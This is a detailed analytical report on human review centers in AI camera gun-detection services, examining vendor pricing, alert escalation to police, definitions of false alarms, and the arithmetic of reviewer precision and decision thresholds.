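# Human Review Centers in Camera Gun Detection and Whether They Stop False Alarms

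## What a gun-detection review center does and how it earns money

A gun-detection review center is a staffed room where analysts check pictures that software has pulled from security-camera video. The software runs on cameras the customer already owns. When it finds something shaped like a gun, an analyst decides whether the picture shows a gun, and a warning goes out only if the analyst approves it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. Most of the public debate concerns schools, but hospitals, transit agencies and shops buy the service too.

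The main company in the business is ZeroEyes, of Conshohocken, Pennsylvania. Military veterans founded it after the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. It calls its review center the ZeroEyes Operations Center. Three rivals, Omnilert, IntelliSee and VOLT, also offer human review, on different terms. All of them present it as the remedy for software that mistakes harmless things for guns. They may well be right, but when an analyst approves a false alarm, a police dispatcher has more reason to believe it because a former soldier, and not just a computer program, has confirmed it.

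### From camera to police

IntelliSee's *Gun & Incident Detection Software Response and Technical Proposal File*, a bid to the state of Iowa, describes a server in the customer's own data center that connects to the live camera feeds and scans them for pixel patterns that match a drawn gun. The server ignores footage with no match. A match comes with a likelihood, and Matthews (2026) explained in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's system sends a match to a person only if its likelihood is above a set level, called the threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer guns but flags more harmless objects. An image that clears the threshold is a raw detection until someone has looked at it.

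Picture quality limits what the software can find. ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a rule of thumb that the object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a standard high-definition picture, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a square roughly 45 pixels on a side. SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit agency, praised the ZeroEyes technology after a yearlong trial but declined to extend the contract because its old analog cameras could not use the software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ZeroEyes raises $53 million, employs over 150*.

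The software cannot detect concealed guns because a camera records the light that comes off surfaces, so a pistol under a jacket leaves no pattern to match. ZeroEyes also excludes holstered weapons. VOLT's software cannot detect guns under clothing or in bags either, although VOLT's *AI Gun Detection That Keeps Working After the First Alert* says it can keep following a person by appearance after a weapon has come into view and disappeared again. The product therefore covers only the short period that begins when someone takes out a gun in front of a camera, whereas a metal detector can find a hidden gun at the door.

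ZeroEyes sends each raw detection to its operations center, where it says staff review every one before any notification goes out. If an analyst judges the threat valid, they dispatch it as a confirmed alert. The customer's staff receive the camera's location, the time, and the image with a box drawn around the suspected gun. According to ZeroEyes, the local 911 center receives the same alert if the customer has enabled a link through RapidSOS, a company that feeds emergency data to 911 centers. Analysts can also phone a list of the customer's contacts. ZeroEyes advertises that this process can take as little as three to five seconds. If someone then judges the alert harmless, a cancellation notice must follow.

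### Prices, contracts and staff

Customers generally pay a subscription for each camera stream, or live feed, that the software analyzes. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reported that the Robinson school district in Texas paid VOLT $385 per stream per year and that Omnilert charged $500, with the rate falling as a school connects more streams. VOLT's list price for schools now starts at $45 per stream per month, or $540 a year, so Robinson either got a discount or bought before a price increase. Monthly prices start at $55 for colleges and $65 for other organizations. A school with 100 cameras would pay VOLT $54,000 a year at the starting rate.

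Large districts pay much less per camera. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert covering about 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. That works out to about $90 per camera per year, less than a fifth of the price Igbonoba reported. Matthews adds that the county allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service. Neither account makes clear whether that sum is part of the contract, or whether "monitoring" means the people rather than the software subscription. If both are true, human review accounts for roughly two thirds of what the county pays.

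ZeroEyes gives no price in its public FAQ, so this report uses contract totals instead. *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* (Lieb and Hanna, 2024) puts the cost of legislation to install the company's technology in schools in two Florida counties at about $929,000. Pennsylvania's crime commission awarded ZeroEyes a $2 million grant for school districts across the state. Public money matters a great deal to the business, and ZeroEyes has worked to shape the conditions states attach to it. Kansas lawmakers wrote a $5 million grant program whose conditions included a patent, a federal anti-terrorism designation and a presence in at least 30 states. Only ZeroEyes met all the conditions, which it had promoted to the lawmakers. Missouri's legislature passed a $2.5 million program that also favored the company. The governors of both states vetoed the money, citing the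 advantage to a single vendor.

Private investors have been a steadier source of money. By July 2024 ZeroEyes had raised more than $100 million in equity and debt, including a $53 million round led by Sorenson Capital that included Intel's venture arm. It then had hundreds of customers and thousands of buildings in 42 states, according to Intel Capital's *AI Gun Detection Pioneer ZeroEyes Secures $53M+ Series B Funding* (2024). Growth since has come partly through security installers who resell the product. In a company release, Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), ZeroEyes reported 98% customer retention and said that sales through such partners had doubled.

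ZeroEyes announced in the same release that its operations center had doubled in size. In mid-2024 the company had more than 150 employees, including those who were not analysts, and about half worked in the Philadelphia area. It ran two centers, one at its headquarters and one in Hawaii. Former soldiers and police officers staff them around the clock. The company markets this background as expertise, which would understandably appeal to a school board or a police chief. But a résumé cannot show how well an analyst recognizes a rifle in a few hundred blurred pixels, which is a somewhat different skill from knowing rifles well. ZeroEyes' *Company News* (2026) reports that the company added knife detection in 2026, which presumably gives the analysts more kinds of images to judge.

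### Why the companies sell the review

Most buyers of security software have dealt with alarms that go off too often. The operations center lets ZeroEyes promise them fewer false alarms without first building better software. The company says it tunes the software first to detect guns and second to limit false positives, because analysts will filter out the mistakes. Their review lets the company sell software that flags too much.

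Its review centers also help ZeroEyes avoid competition. Public bodies normally have to invite bids, but many can skip that step if only one firm sells what they need, and vendors supply "sole source" letters to support the exception. In one such letter, in the files of the Glassboro school board in New Jersey, ZeroEyes calls itself the only provider of gun-detection video software with its own US-based monitoring centers, and promises that their work "eliminates the potential" for false positives reaching the client. The company made a similar case to state legislatures. Its co-founder Rob Huberty told the Inquirer that the legislation it backed would have required image reviewers to hold federal and industry certifications, as its own staff do. Some of the company's other features are no longer unique. IntelliSee, for example, now holds a federal anti-terrorism designation too, which probably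 makes the in-house centers more valuable to ZeroEyes as a selling point.

Omnilert says it lets customers choose who reviews detections, while some rivals force customers to use the rivals' own monitoring and others provide none.

Human review helps sell the system, but it is expensive to staff. A center that never closes has to fill 168 hours a week for every seat, which takes a little over four full-time workers, not counting vacation cover. VOLT's fact sheet cites the University of Illinois Chicago for a saving of roughly $236,000 a year on one round-the-clock security position. At that rate, Baltimore County's $560,000 would pay for fewer than two and a half positions. Review is affordable only because one analyst can serve many customers at once.

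A flat subscription covers the cost of human review only if analysts have few pictures to check. Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that an analyst costs $25 an hour and spends ten seconds on each raw detection, or about seven cents a picture. A camera that produces one raw detection a day then costs $25 a year to review. A camera over a crowded entrance that produces ten a day costs about $250, half of Omnilert's $500 price, and this ignores the hours when analysts sit waiting. The vendor charges by the camera, but its review costs rise with the number of raw detections, and ZeroEyes notes that false positives vary greatly with the human activity in view. A vendor whose software flags too much must hire more analysts, rush the ones it has, or raise the detection threshold and miss more guns. Improving the software is a better solution, and IntelliSee says it releases a retrained model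 about every two weeks. A school on a flat subscription cannot easily tell which of these its vendor has chosen.

### Who decides, and who can call the police

At ZeroEyes, an in-house analyst confirms or rejects the raw detection. A confirmed alert can reach the 911 center at the same time as the school. The customer draws up the contact list and decides whether to turn on the 911 link beforehand. Once the link is on, the police can be alerted without anyone at the school agreeing first.

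In Baltimore County, two groups review the images. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff screen the raw detections and forward those they do not dismiss to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts its description at the second step, in which trained staff in the Department of School Safety validate or cancel the alert and notify the county police if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations for awareness only, but anyone who receives an alert can still call a police officer, as one Baltimore County principal did in October 2025 after the safety staff had canceled the alert.

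Baltimore County's setup is one of several that Omnilert sells. According to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats*, alerts can be reviewed by Omnilert's monitoring centers, the customer's own security team or an outside monitoring firm, and whoever confirms the gun can call police, lock doors and sound alarms with a tap. Omnilert also offers to send alerts "verified or unverified" to a customer's security center, according to its *Verification & Escalation*. If the alerts are unverified, Omnilert supplies only the software, and the school's own staff review them.

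IntelliSee has a dedicated team of reviewers through RapidSOS, the same firm that carries ZeroEyes' alerts to 911 centers. The reviewers get at least 120 hours of introductory training. They send clear emergencies to 911 and the customer, provided the customer has opted in to 911 calls, and they don't report obvious mistakes to anyone outside the company. They send anything in between to the customer alone, labeled "Potential Weapon Detected - Unclear", and the customer decides whether to call. The other companies do not describe an option like this. It is sensible because an unsure reviewer does not have to choose between alerting nobody and sending armed officers.

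VOLT employs its own reviewers around the world rather than using a partner firm. Igbonoba said they decide whether to alert school officials or local authorities. According to the company's current product page, a reviewer checks each alert by default before it reaches designated school staff, but its fact sheet also lists automatic notice to law enforcement through RapidSOS. A VOLT customer should ask which of these it has bought.

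| Arrangement | Who reviews the raw detection | Who can bring in the police |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes | ZeroEyes analysts | The analyst, directly, if the customer has enabled the 911 link; the customer as well |
| Omnilert in Baltimore County | Omnilert staff, then district safety staff | District safety staff, under the district's protocol |
| Omnilert with customer review | The customer's own team or a monitoring firm it picks | Whoever confirms the gun |
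| IntelliSee | A dedicated team through RapidSOS | The reviewer, in a clear emergency and with the customer's prior consent; otherwise the customer |
| VOLT | VOLT reviewers, by default | The customer's staff; also VOLT, through RapidSOS |

### What counts as a false alarm

People use the phrase "false alarm" for three different events, and companies and their critics often mean different ones.

In the plainest case the analyst confirms a harmless object, such as a clarinet or a bag of chips. Everybody calls that an error.

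Replicas are more contentious. Robinson's VOLT system sent alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game and for a color guard rifle. It also flagged a theater prop sword, which is a harmless object, not a replica gun. To a parent, the replica alerts are mistakes, but a vendor can answer that the object looked like a gun and that a person should check. IntelliSee went further when Iowa asked it for successful firearm detections. The company listed two teenagers playing cops and robbers with realistic toy guns among its detections of "actual weapons".

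The software also detects real guns in lawful hands. IntelliSee's software detected a school police officer who had drawn his weapon to show it to students, and it has picked up gun salutes at funerals. Huberty said in 2024 that ZeroEyes had relayed more than 1,000 incidents, some involving people who may have been carrying legally, such as police. In these cases the software correctly identified a gun, but the alert may not have been worth sending.

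The clearest convention is to use "false alarm" only for a confirmed alert when no firearm was present, to count replicas and toys separately, and not to treat lawful guns as errors. The choice of convention can greatly change the reported accuracy. For example, ten confirmed alerts might show four police officers' pistols, three replicas, two harmless objects and one intruder with a gun. A vendor that counts replicas as successes can report 80% accuracy, while a critic who counts only threats can report 10%. Precision, the share of alerts that show a real gun, is 50%.

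Even an accurately reported precision figure is little help in judging the analysts, because good software could achieve the same precision without them. Judging them requires two other measures. The hit rate is the share of raw detections showing a real gun that analysts confirm, and the false-confirmation rate is the share of raw detections without a real gun that they confirm anyway. Calculating either rate requires knowing which detections the analysts rejected, and a company like ZeroEyes does not send those images to customers as alerts.

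## How many detections reach the reviewers and how many they must reject

ZeroEyes prioritizes finding guns and leaves the software's mistakes for analysts to catch, so its operations center receives a great many pictures of harmless things. When nearly all the pictures are harmless, even a tiny error rate among the analysts can produce as many false alarms as real ones.

### What a low threshold buys

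The threshold is hard to place because the software gives some guns and some harmless objects similar scores. A rifle in good light scores high, but a black pistol against a black jacket may score no higher than an umbrella, and a threshold low enough to catch the pistol would then flag the umbrella too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 52 guns pass in front of a vendor's cameras. At a strict threshold, the software flags 45 of them and 20,000 harmless objects. At a looser threshold, it flags 50 guns and 99,950 harmless objects. The looser threshold finds five more guns, but reviewers must check about 16,000 extra pictures for each one. At the seven cents a picture assumed earlier, that costs roughly $1,100 per additional gun, which seems reasonable if one of the five is held by someone about to shoot.

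Reading more video frames also helps the software detect guns, but it creates more chances for false alarms. Around 2020, the ZeroEyes software captured ten frames a second, according to Technical.ly's *ZeroEyes uses AI to identify guns in mass shooter situations*. A pistol or a cordless drill in view for three seconds therefore had thirty chances to clear the threshold.

A loose threshold would be useless without reviewers. In company publicity carried by Security Informed's *ZeroEyes*, Bryan Carper, a customer's security director, said that a neighboring district had bought a different system that produced so many false positives that staff ignored its alarms. The problem is older than the gun-detection business. *The Ratio of False to Valid Alerts is Key* (2009), from the surveillance-industry publication IPVM, estimated that fewer than one in 1,000 alarms from software that looks for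 abandoned bags would be valid, because people put bags down all the time and hardly ever leave bombs. It recommended dedicated monitoring staff, since operators with other duties would probably give up on such a system.

Tim Sulzer, ZeroEyes' chief technology officer, said on the podcast The Deep View that customers "will never receive a false positive" because of human review, but the arithmetic does not support such an absolute claim.

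### The precision of confirmed alerts

Let p be the share of raw detections that show a real gun. Analysts confirm a share h of the real guns (the hit rate) and a share f of everything else (the false-confirmation rate). Out of N raw detections, pN show guns, and analysts confirm phN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N do not, and analysts confirm (1 − p)fN of those by mistake. Precision is the number of confirmed guns divided by the number of all confirmed alerts, and N cancels:

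precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

At the looser threshold in the invented example, 50 of the 100,000 raw detections were real guns, so p is 0.0005. Suppose the analysts are very good, with h = 0.98 and f = 0.0005, and none of the harmless objects is a replica. They confirm 49 of the 50 guns. They reject about 99,900 of the harmless pictures, or 99.95%, and confirm the other 50. Customers receive 99 alerts, about half of them false.

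The vendor could truthfully advertise that its analysts remove 99.95% of the software's mistakes, even though half of the calls to police would be false alarms.

In terms of odds, the chance that a picture shows a gun before review is 1 to 1,999. Review multiplies those odds by h/f, here 1,960, which makes them roughly even. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely change the precision, because it would add only one gun. Precision depends mainly on how f compares with p. If the two are about equal, about half the alerts are false. For 99% precision in this example, the analysts could wrongly confirm only one harmless picture in 200,000.

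The table keeps the hit rate at 98% and varies the other two quantities. All the numbers are invented.

| Real guns per 100,000 raw detections | Precision if analysts wrongly confirm 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 50 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 500 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The same analysts can therefore look excellent or poor depending on what the software sends them. At the strict threshold, it would send them 45 guns and 20,000 harmless objects. They would confirm 44 of the guns and 10 of the harmless objects, for a precision of 81%. The loose threshold would give customers five more real alerts and forty more false ones. Review removes most of the extra false detections that a low threshold produces, but some still reach the school and the police.

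### How many pictures analysts see

The figures ZeroEyes publishes mostly describe the images its software scans rather than those its reviewers see. Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection* puts the total at over three billion images a day, which agrees with the 36,000 a second given on ZeroEyes' own site. Almost none of those images reach a person, because the software forwards a picture only when it suspects a firearm. The volume has since grown, and ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* counts more than seven trillion frames in the first ten months of 2026, or about 23 billion a day. It describes the potential threats among them only as "a very small fraction of frames".

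*Guns In Plain Sight* (2025), a ZeroEyes marketing report, gives a more promising figure, stating that "approximately 124,000 images were processed each day". It does not define "processed". The word cannot cover every image the software scanned, since that figure is three billion, about 24,000 times as many. The 124,000 could be raw detections, or images that the company stored or the software examined more closely. The commercial edition repeats the number, so the number does not seem to cover only schools. If all 124,000 went to analysts, the center received about 1.4 images a second, day and night.

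Staffing provides a rough check. In a job advertisement, ZeroEyes tells applicants to expect "hundreds to thousands of still images per shift", in four ten-hour shifts a week. At 1,000 pictures a shift, 124,000 a day would take 217 analysts, but Lloyd's, the insurance market, lists only 175 employees for the whole company. At 5,000 a shift, or one picture every seven seconds, 43 analysts could do it. So all 124,000 could have gone to analysts, but only if they typically reviewed several thousand pictures each per shift.

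An older figure gives a much lower estimate. Technical.ly reported two to three false positives a day across more than 50 cameras, or about one per camera every three weeks. Intel Capital's *Advancements in AI Providing a Path to Safer People and Property* says ZeroEyes later had "tens of thousands" of cameras. At the old rate, 30,000 cameras would produce only about 1,500 false positives a day, too few to explain the thousands per shift in the job advertisement. A third estimate starts from a guess that ZeroEyes has 50 analysts. On the advertised schedule, they would fill about 29 shifts a day, and at 300 to 3,000 pictures per shift they would review between 9,000 and 86,000 pictures a day. Tens of thousands a day seems most likely, but this is a guess, and ZeroEyes could settle the question by publishing its daily total.

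A daily average also understates the busiest moments. Sulzer said most false positives come when the most people are moving in front of cameras, which in a school means the five minutes between classes, so ZeroEyes puts more analysts on duty from about 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If three quarters of the 124,000 pictures arrived in those nine hours, the rate would be almost three a second, and higher when many schools change classes at once. Sulzer also said headcount grows roughly in line with the number of cameras, so the company apparently does not expect to handle growth by giving each analyst more to review.

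The published totals can be used to estimate an upper limit for f. ZeroEyes sent 4,659 customer notifications in the first ten months of 2026, about 15 a day. If 124,000 pictures a day reached analysts, the f of 1 in 2,000 from the invented example would produce 62 false alarms a day, about four times the total number of notifications. Either f is much lower or the analysts see far fewer pictures. At 124,000 pictures a day, f would be only about 1 in 8,000 even if all 15 notifications were false. This limit is rough because the two figures come from different years and one notification may cover several pictures of the same event. The notifications may also include knives and intruders, which the company now looks for.

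Even that accuracy may not be enough, because real guns may be rarer than in the example. *Guns In Plain Sight* counts 2,273 true positives in 2025 as of July, or about 11 a day. At 124,000 pictures a day, that is one gun for roughly every 12,000 pictures. Analysts would then need an f of about 1 in 12,000 for even half their alerts to be right. The count of guns is doubtful, because the FAQ on the ZeroEyes site mentions only "over 1,000" verified dispatches of actual weapons, though that figure may be older. *Guns In Plain Sight* also counts guns rather than pictures, and one gun can appear in many pictures, so the share of pictures showing a gun could be well above 1 in 12,000.

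### Why software and analysts make the same mistakes

So far f has been a single number, but some harmless pictures are more likely to fool an analyst than others. Analysts see the frames that the software picked out of billions because they look most like guns. These often look like guns to people too, whereas a person shown random pictures from a school corridor would almost never see a gun that was not there.

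Sulzer said an airsoft rifle from a local Walmart is almost indistinguishable from a real AR-style rifle. He said students paint over or remove the orange tips that mark replicas, and point cell phones at each other as if they were pistols. Analysts also see toy guns and the drill rifles of school military-training programs every day, according to Sulzer. These daily sightings do not fit well with the statement in *Guns In Plain Sight* that the software automatically filters out replicas and toys. People make similar mistakes at close range. The ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, warned that gun detectors could lead to more tragic confrontations over phones, toys and other everyday objects that police have mistaken for firearms.

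In a second invented example, 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless pictures are close look-alikes, such as a phone in a two-handed grip, and analysts confirm 5% of them as guns. The rest show things like shadows and umbrellas, and analysts confirm one in 100,000. The average f is still about 0.0005 and the total is still about 50 false alarms, but all except about one come from the look-alikes, which make up 1% of the pictures. An analyst could therefore practice on thousands of umbrellas without a mistake and still confirm 5% of the look-alikes.

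Adding a second analyst would therefore help less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. If two analysts with an f of 0.0005 made unrelated mistakes, and both had to approve an alert, they would let through one false alarm in about four million raw detections. But if each analyst wrongly confirms 5% of the 1,000 look-alikes in every 100,000 detections, both would confirm two or three of them. That is a hundred times as many false alarms, though still far fewer than the 50 that one analyst would let through. This estimate also assumes that a look-alike that fools one analyst is no more likely than the others to fool the second. If the same blurred phones fool both, the second analyst would prevent almost no false alarms.

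Software and analysts also tend to miss the same guns. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) lists the usual causes of missed guns, including hands that cover the weapon, shadows and poor image quality, all of which also make a gun harder for a person to see. ZeroEyes' *World-Class Gun Detection Is Not a Checkbox* describes its software detecting a small black gun on a black background that "many people would miss", but an analyst then had to recognize the same gun. Analysts are probably most likely to reject the five extra guns that a loose threshold finds, so their hit rate on those guns may be well below 98%.

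Reviewers are less likely to repeat the software's errors when they have information it did not have, and each of the following sources helps much more than a second look at the same still image. ZeroEyes (2026) says its analysts check additional camera angles "if available". Customers can also warn the center about a planned drill. Omnilert points out that reviewers at the site may recognize the people in the picture or know about a play rehearsal.

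Developers can also give the software more information. The pose paper uses the person's body position as well as the object's appearance, which should help the software reject a gun-shaped object on a wall but not a phone that a student is aiming like a pistol. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) trains its detector on pictures of harmless hand-held objects and penalizes it for classifying them as weapons. ZeroEyes says its staff study both false and true positives to improve the model. As the software improves, analysts should get fewer pictures, but the remaining ones will tend to be harder to judge. A vendor's f could then get worse even as its customers receive fewer false alarms.

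### Putting a second model before the analyst

Some developers now use another AI model to screen detections before a person sees them, generally a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture or video clip. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice* describes a service that responds to a detector's alert by fetching the matching video (ten seconds by default) and giving it to the model with a question, such as whether two vehicles collided. The model looks at five frames by default. The service then marks the alert "confirmed", "rejected" or, if the check itself failed, "unverified".

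NVIDIA's tuning example handles ten alerts a second, with five parallel workers each taking half a second per alert, so it could easily handle 1.4 a second. There is less evidence about accuracy than about speed. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (2026) says operators will review only verified incidents, but gives no error rates. The company's public-safety package so far covers only tailgating, in which an intruder follows an authorized person through a secure door.

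Gun detection is also moving toward more layers of AI checks. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) combines weapon detection with a two-stage check by a vision-language model. Lumana's *The 2026 Buyer's Guide to AI Gun Detection* advertises "multi-layer AI verification" with optional human monitoring. Sulzer expects ZeroEyes to add more AI layers too, but he does not expect them ever to replace the analysts, partly because someone has to talk to the customer during an emergency.

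In the formula, let a be the share of real guns that the second model passes on to the analyst, and b the share of harmless pictures that it passes on. The analysts' own rates become h′ and f′, because they now see a different mix of pictures:

precision = p·a·h′ / (p·a·h′ + (1 − p)·b·f′)

If the second model passes 95% of guns (a = 0.95) and 10% of harmless objects (b = 0.10), the 100,000 raw detections shrink to about 10,000, including 47 or 48 of the 50 guns. If the analysts' rates stay the same, they confirm about 47 guns and only 5 harmless objects, and precision rises from 50% to 90%. But if the second model throws out only umbrellas and shadows and passes every look-alike, the analysts' false-alarm rate on the remaining objects, f′, is ten times as high as f. The vendor still cuts its review work by 90%, but its customers don't benefit, because the analysts send out the same 50 false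 alarms as before and precision falls slightly, to 48%.

The real result would probably fall between these extremes. Ten seconds of video may let a model identify a phone that looks like a pistol in a still image, because the person later raises it to their ear. If the model removed half of the look-alikes, precision would be about 65%. A vendor could also use the saved labor to lower the detector's threshold again and find more guns, which would undo some of the gain in precision.

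The screening model can reject a real gun before any person sees it. The method in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) carries a similar risk, because a classifier first discards clips that seem to contain no gun and the detector searches only the rest. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on surveillance footage of crimes ranging from shoplifting to shootings, using yes-or-no questions about one frame per second. The most reliable model cut review time by more than 85% and flagged something potentially relevant in more than 66% of the videos. It flagged nothing in up to a third of them, although in some of those the crime may have happened out of view. The models were small, and larger ones would probably do better.

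In VESSI, an "unclear" answer from the model raises no alert. That may be acceptable for an investigator who can return to the footage later, but it is a poor rule for a school, where unclear pictures should go to an analyst. Checking a random sample of the rejected pictures would catch few mistakes. In the invented example, the second model discards about 90,000 pictures, two or three of which show guns, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include none of those.

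## How an analyst decides from an image in seconds

Images that get past the software go to a human analyst. According to ZeroEyes, each image appears on the analyst's screen with a green box around the suspected gun. The analyst enhances the image to see whether the gun is real, which the company says can take less than a second, and then either presses "dispatch" or marks the detection as a false positive. A technician told Ileto (2026), in *Conshohocken‑based ZeroEyes uses AI to detect weapons and prevent violence nationwide*, that the analyst looks at the box and decides "gun or no gun".

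A 2026 information sheet from ZeroEyes describes a fuller check, in which the analyst considers the object, how the person is behaving (for example, whether they are brandishing the gun), and who nearby might be in danger. A single still image shows little about behavior or bystanders, and nobody could assess all of this in under a second. The one-second figure probably applies to easy pictures, such as an umbrella, and the fuller check to the few images that really look like guns.

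An analyst can reject a picture with one click, but confirming one requires phone calls. One analyst calls the customer's contacts while another calls the 911 center. If there is no RapidSOS link, they have to describe what they saw to a police dispatcher. In a job posting, ZeroEyes asks analysts to monitor alerts "for hours at a time with unwavering focus", and also to troubleshoot the company's systems, follow up on technical tickets and handle customers' requests.

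### What the three to five seconds cover

ZeroEyes advertises "3-5 seconds" almost everywhere, but the figure doesn't always cover the same part of the process. On the operations center's page, it is the time from verification to notification, which excludes the analyst's decision. In the 2026 sheet, it is how quickly analysts can verify an alert. In ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design*, it is the time from detection until first responders get the alert. The company release that Police Magazine carried in January 2026 also counts from detection, and in a ZeroEyes brochure on the Iowa legislature's website, the company promises to detect, verify and dispatch in the same time.

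These versions leave the analyst very different amounts of time. Huberty told Ileto that a detection takes "probably about a second" to appear on the screen. If everything from detection to dispatch takes three seconds, the analyst has at most two, including the time to enlarge the picture and press the button. If verification and notification take three to five seconds each, the whole process takes seven to eleven seconds, which would still be much faster than waiting for a witness to call 911.

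Under any of these definitions, "as fast as" describes a best case. ZeroEyes could truthfully use the phrase if its quickest alert took three seconds and its typical alert took thirty. The company acknowledges that weak Wi-Fi or mobile coverage at a customer's site can delay alerts, and its home page now advertises alerts "often in a matter of seconds". It gives no median in any of these places. A school would learn much more from the median and the time that the slowest tenth of alerts take, and ZeroEyes presumably has the timestamps to calculate both.

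### The standard in the Seminole County contract

A clause in at least one customer's contract requires the operator to look at each image "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The journalist Todd Feathers quoted the clause in *ZeroEyes accuracy data*, a public-records request to the school district in Seminole County, Florida. If operators find "reasonable cause to conclude" that the image shows a person with a weapon, they send an alert. If they find reasonable cause to conclude that it doesn't, they only log the image. They make these decisions in their "sole and absolute discretion".

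The rule doesn't define "reasonable cause" as a probability, and its two halves can overlap or leave a gap. A blurred picture of a boy holding something long and dark might give reasonable cause for both conclusions or for neither, and the clause then leaves the decision to the operator's discretion. The company understandably wants to avoid arguing with a customer's lawyers about every blurred picture, but the clause gives a district little support for a complaint that an analyst was careless.

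The clause also covers only whether someone has a weapon, and omits the 2026 sheet's questions about behavior and danger. A police officer carrying a rifle would meet the standard. ZeroEyes may well tell its analysts to ignore uniformed officers, but the contract refers to the company's "then current" policies for sending alerts, so the company can change them without renegotiating the contract.

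### How costs move the decision

Psychologists analyze yes-or-no judgments like this one with signal detection theory. It separates how well people can tell two things apart (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before they say yes (their criterion). Two analysts with equal sensitivity can have very different false-alarm rates if one needs more evidence to say yes.

Let L be the likelihood ratio of a picture, meaning how many times more probable the picture would be if the object were a gun than if it were harmless. As before, p is the share of raw detections that show a real gun. After looking, the odds that the picture shows a gun are L × p/(1 − p). Rejecting a real gun has a cost, C_miss, and confirming a harmless object has a cost, C_false. An analyst who wants to keep the expected cost down should confirm when

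L × p/(1 − p) × C_miss > C_false

which is the same as

L > ((1 − p)/p) × (C_false/C_miss)

With p at 0.0005, (1 − p)/p is 1,999. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the picture must be 1,999 times as probable with a gun as without one, and at that cutoff the chance of a gun is 50%. If a miss is 10,000 times worse than a false alarm, the cutoff falls to about 0.2. A picture at this cutoff is five times as probable without a gun as with one, and the chance that it shows a gun is about 1 in 10,000. A smudge that is equally probable with or without a gun has an L of 1, which is above the cutoff, so an analyst who followed the rule would send the police.

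The table applies the rule to the 100,000 raw detections from the earlier example. It assumes that the analysts are as skilled as in that example, where they confirmed 98% of guns and one in 2,000 harmless objects. It also assumes that how gun-like the pictures look follows two bell curves of equal width, one for guns and one for everything else. Only the criterion changes from row to row.

| How bad is a miss, compared with a false alarm? | Cutoff for L | Guns confirmed, out of 50 | Harmless objects confirmed, out of 99,950 | Precision |
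|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1,999 | 45 | 2 | 95% |
| 100 times worse | 20 | 49 | 61 | 44% |
| 1,000 times worse | 2 | 50 | about 250 | 16% |
| 10,000 times worse | 0.2 | 50 | about 890 | 5% |

The original analysts, who raised 50 false alarms, acted as if a miss were about 73 times worse than a false alarm. Raising that ratio from 100 to 10,000 catches less than one more gun on average and adds more than 800 false alarms. Real images will not fit two neat curves, because a small group of look-alikes causes most of the false alarms, so a strict cutoff would probably remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

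A ratio of 10,000 is easy to justify for a school shooter, but p counts every visible gun. Many of those guns belong to police officers or other people carrying them lawfully, and missing them does almost no harm. Suppose an attacker holds one visible gun in 100. If missing the attacker is 10,000 times worse than a false alarm and missing the others does no harm, the average miss is only 100 times worse, and the cutoff goes back up to 20. An appeal to caution, such as the one ZeroEyes made after an alert about a clarinet, should be based on this average.

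ZeroEyes also probably has more to lose from missing a real gun than from raising a false alarm. If an analyst rejects a picture of someone who then opens fire, the log will contain that picture, and the company could lose much of its business. Customers who get too many false alarms may leave too, but a false alarm mostly harms the person the police confront. The company therefore probably has an incentive to confirm more doubtful pictures than the public would want.

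In these terms, "reasonable cause" could mean almost any cutoff. The cutoff is about 222 if the phrase means a one-in-ten chance of a gun, and about 20 if one in a hundred is enough. IntelliSee's "unclear" label partly solves this problem by giving reviewers two cutoffs, a high one for calling 911 and a lower one for telling the customer.

### When guns are rare

The formula gives the amount of evidence an analyst should want, but it doesn't describe what people actually do when a target rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues started a large literature on this behavior in 2005. They had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. When it was rare, people made about four times as many errors, nearly all of them misses.

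Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search task with targets in 1–30% of the images to one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted toward answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Their ability to tell whether a target was present hardly changed. In individual experiments, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

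Under the formula, people are right to demand more evidence when targets are rare. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the cutoff would be 1 when half the pictures show guns and 1,999 when one in 2,000 does. But a miss is worse, and people who forget that will demand too much evidence.

Professional experience does not seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Airport screeners work at a similar pace and also "decide within seconds", according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although the rarity of targets probably doesn't fully explain the 95% figure.

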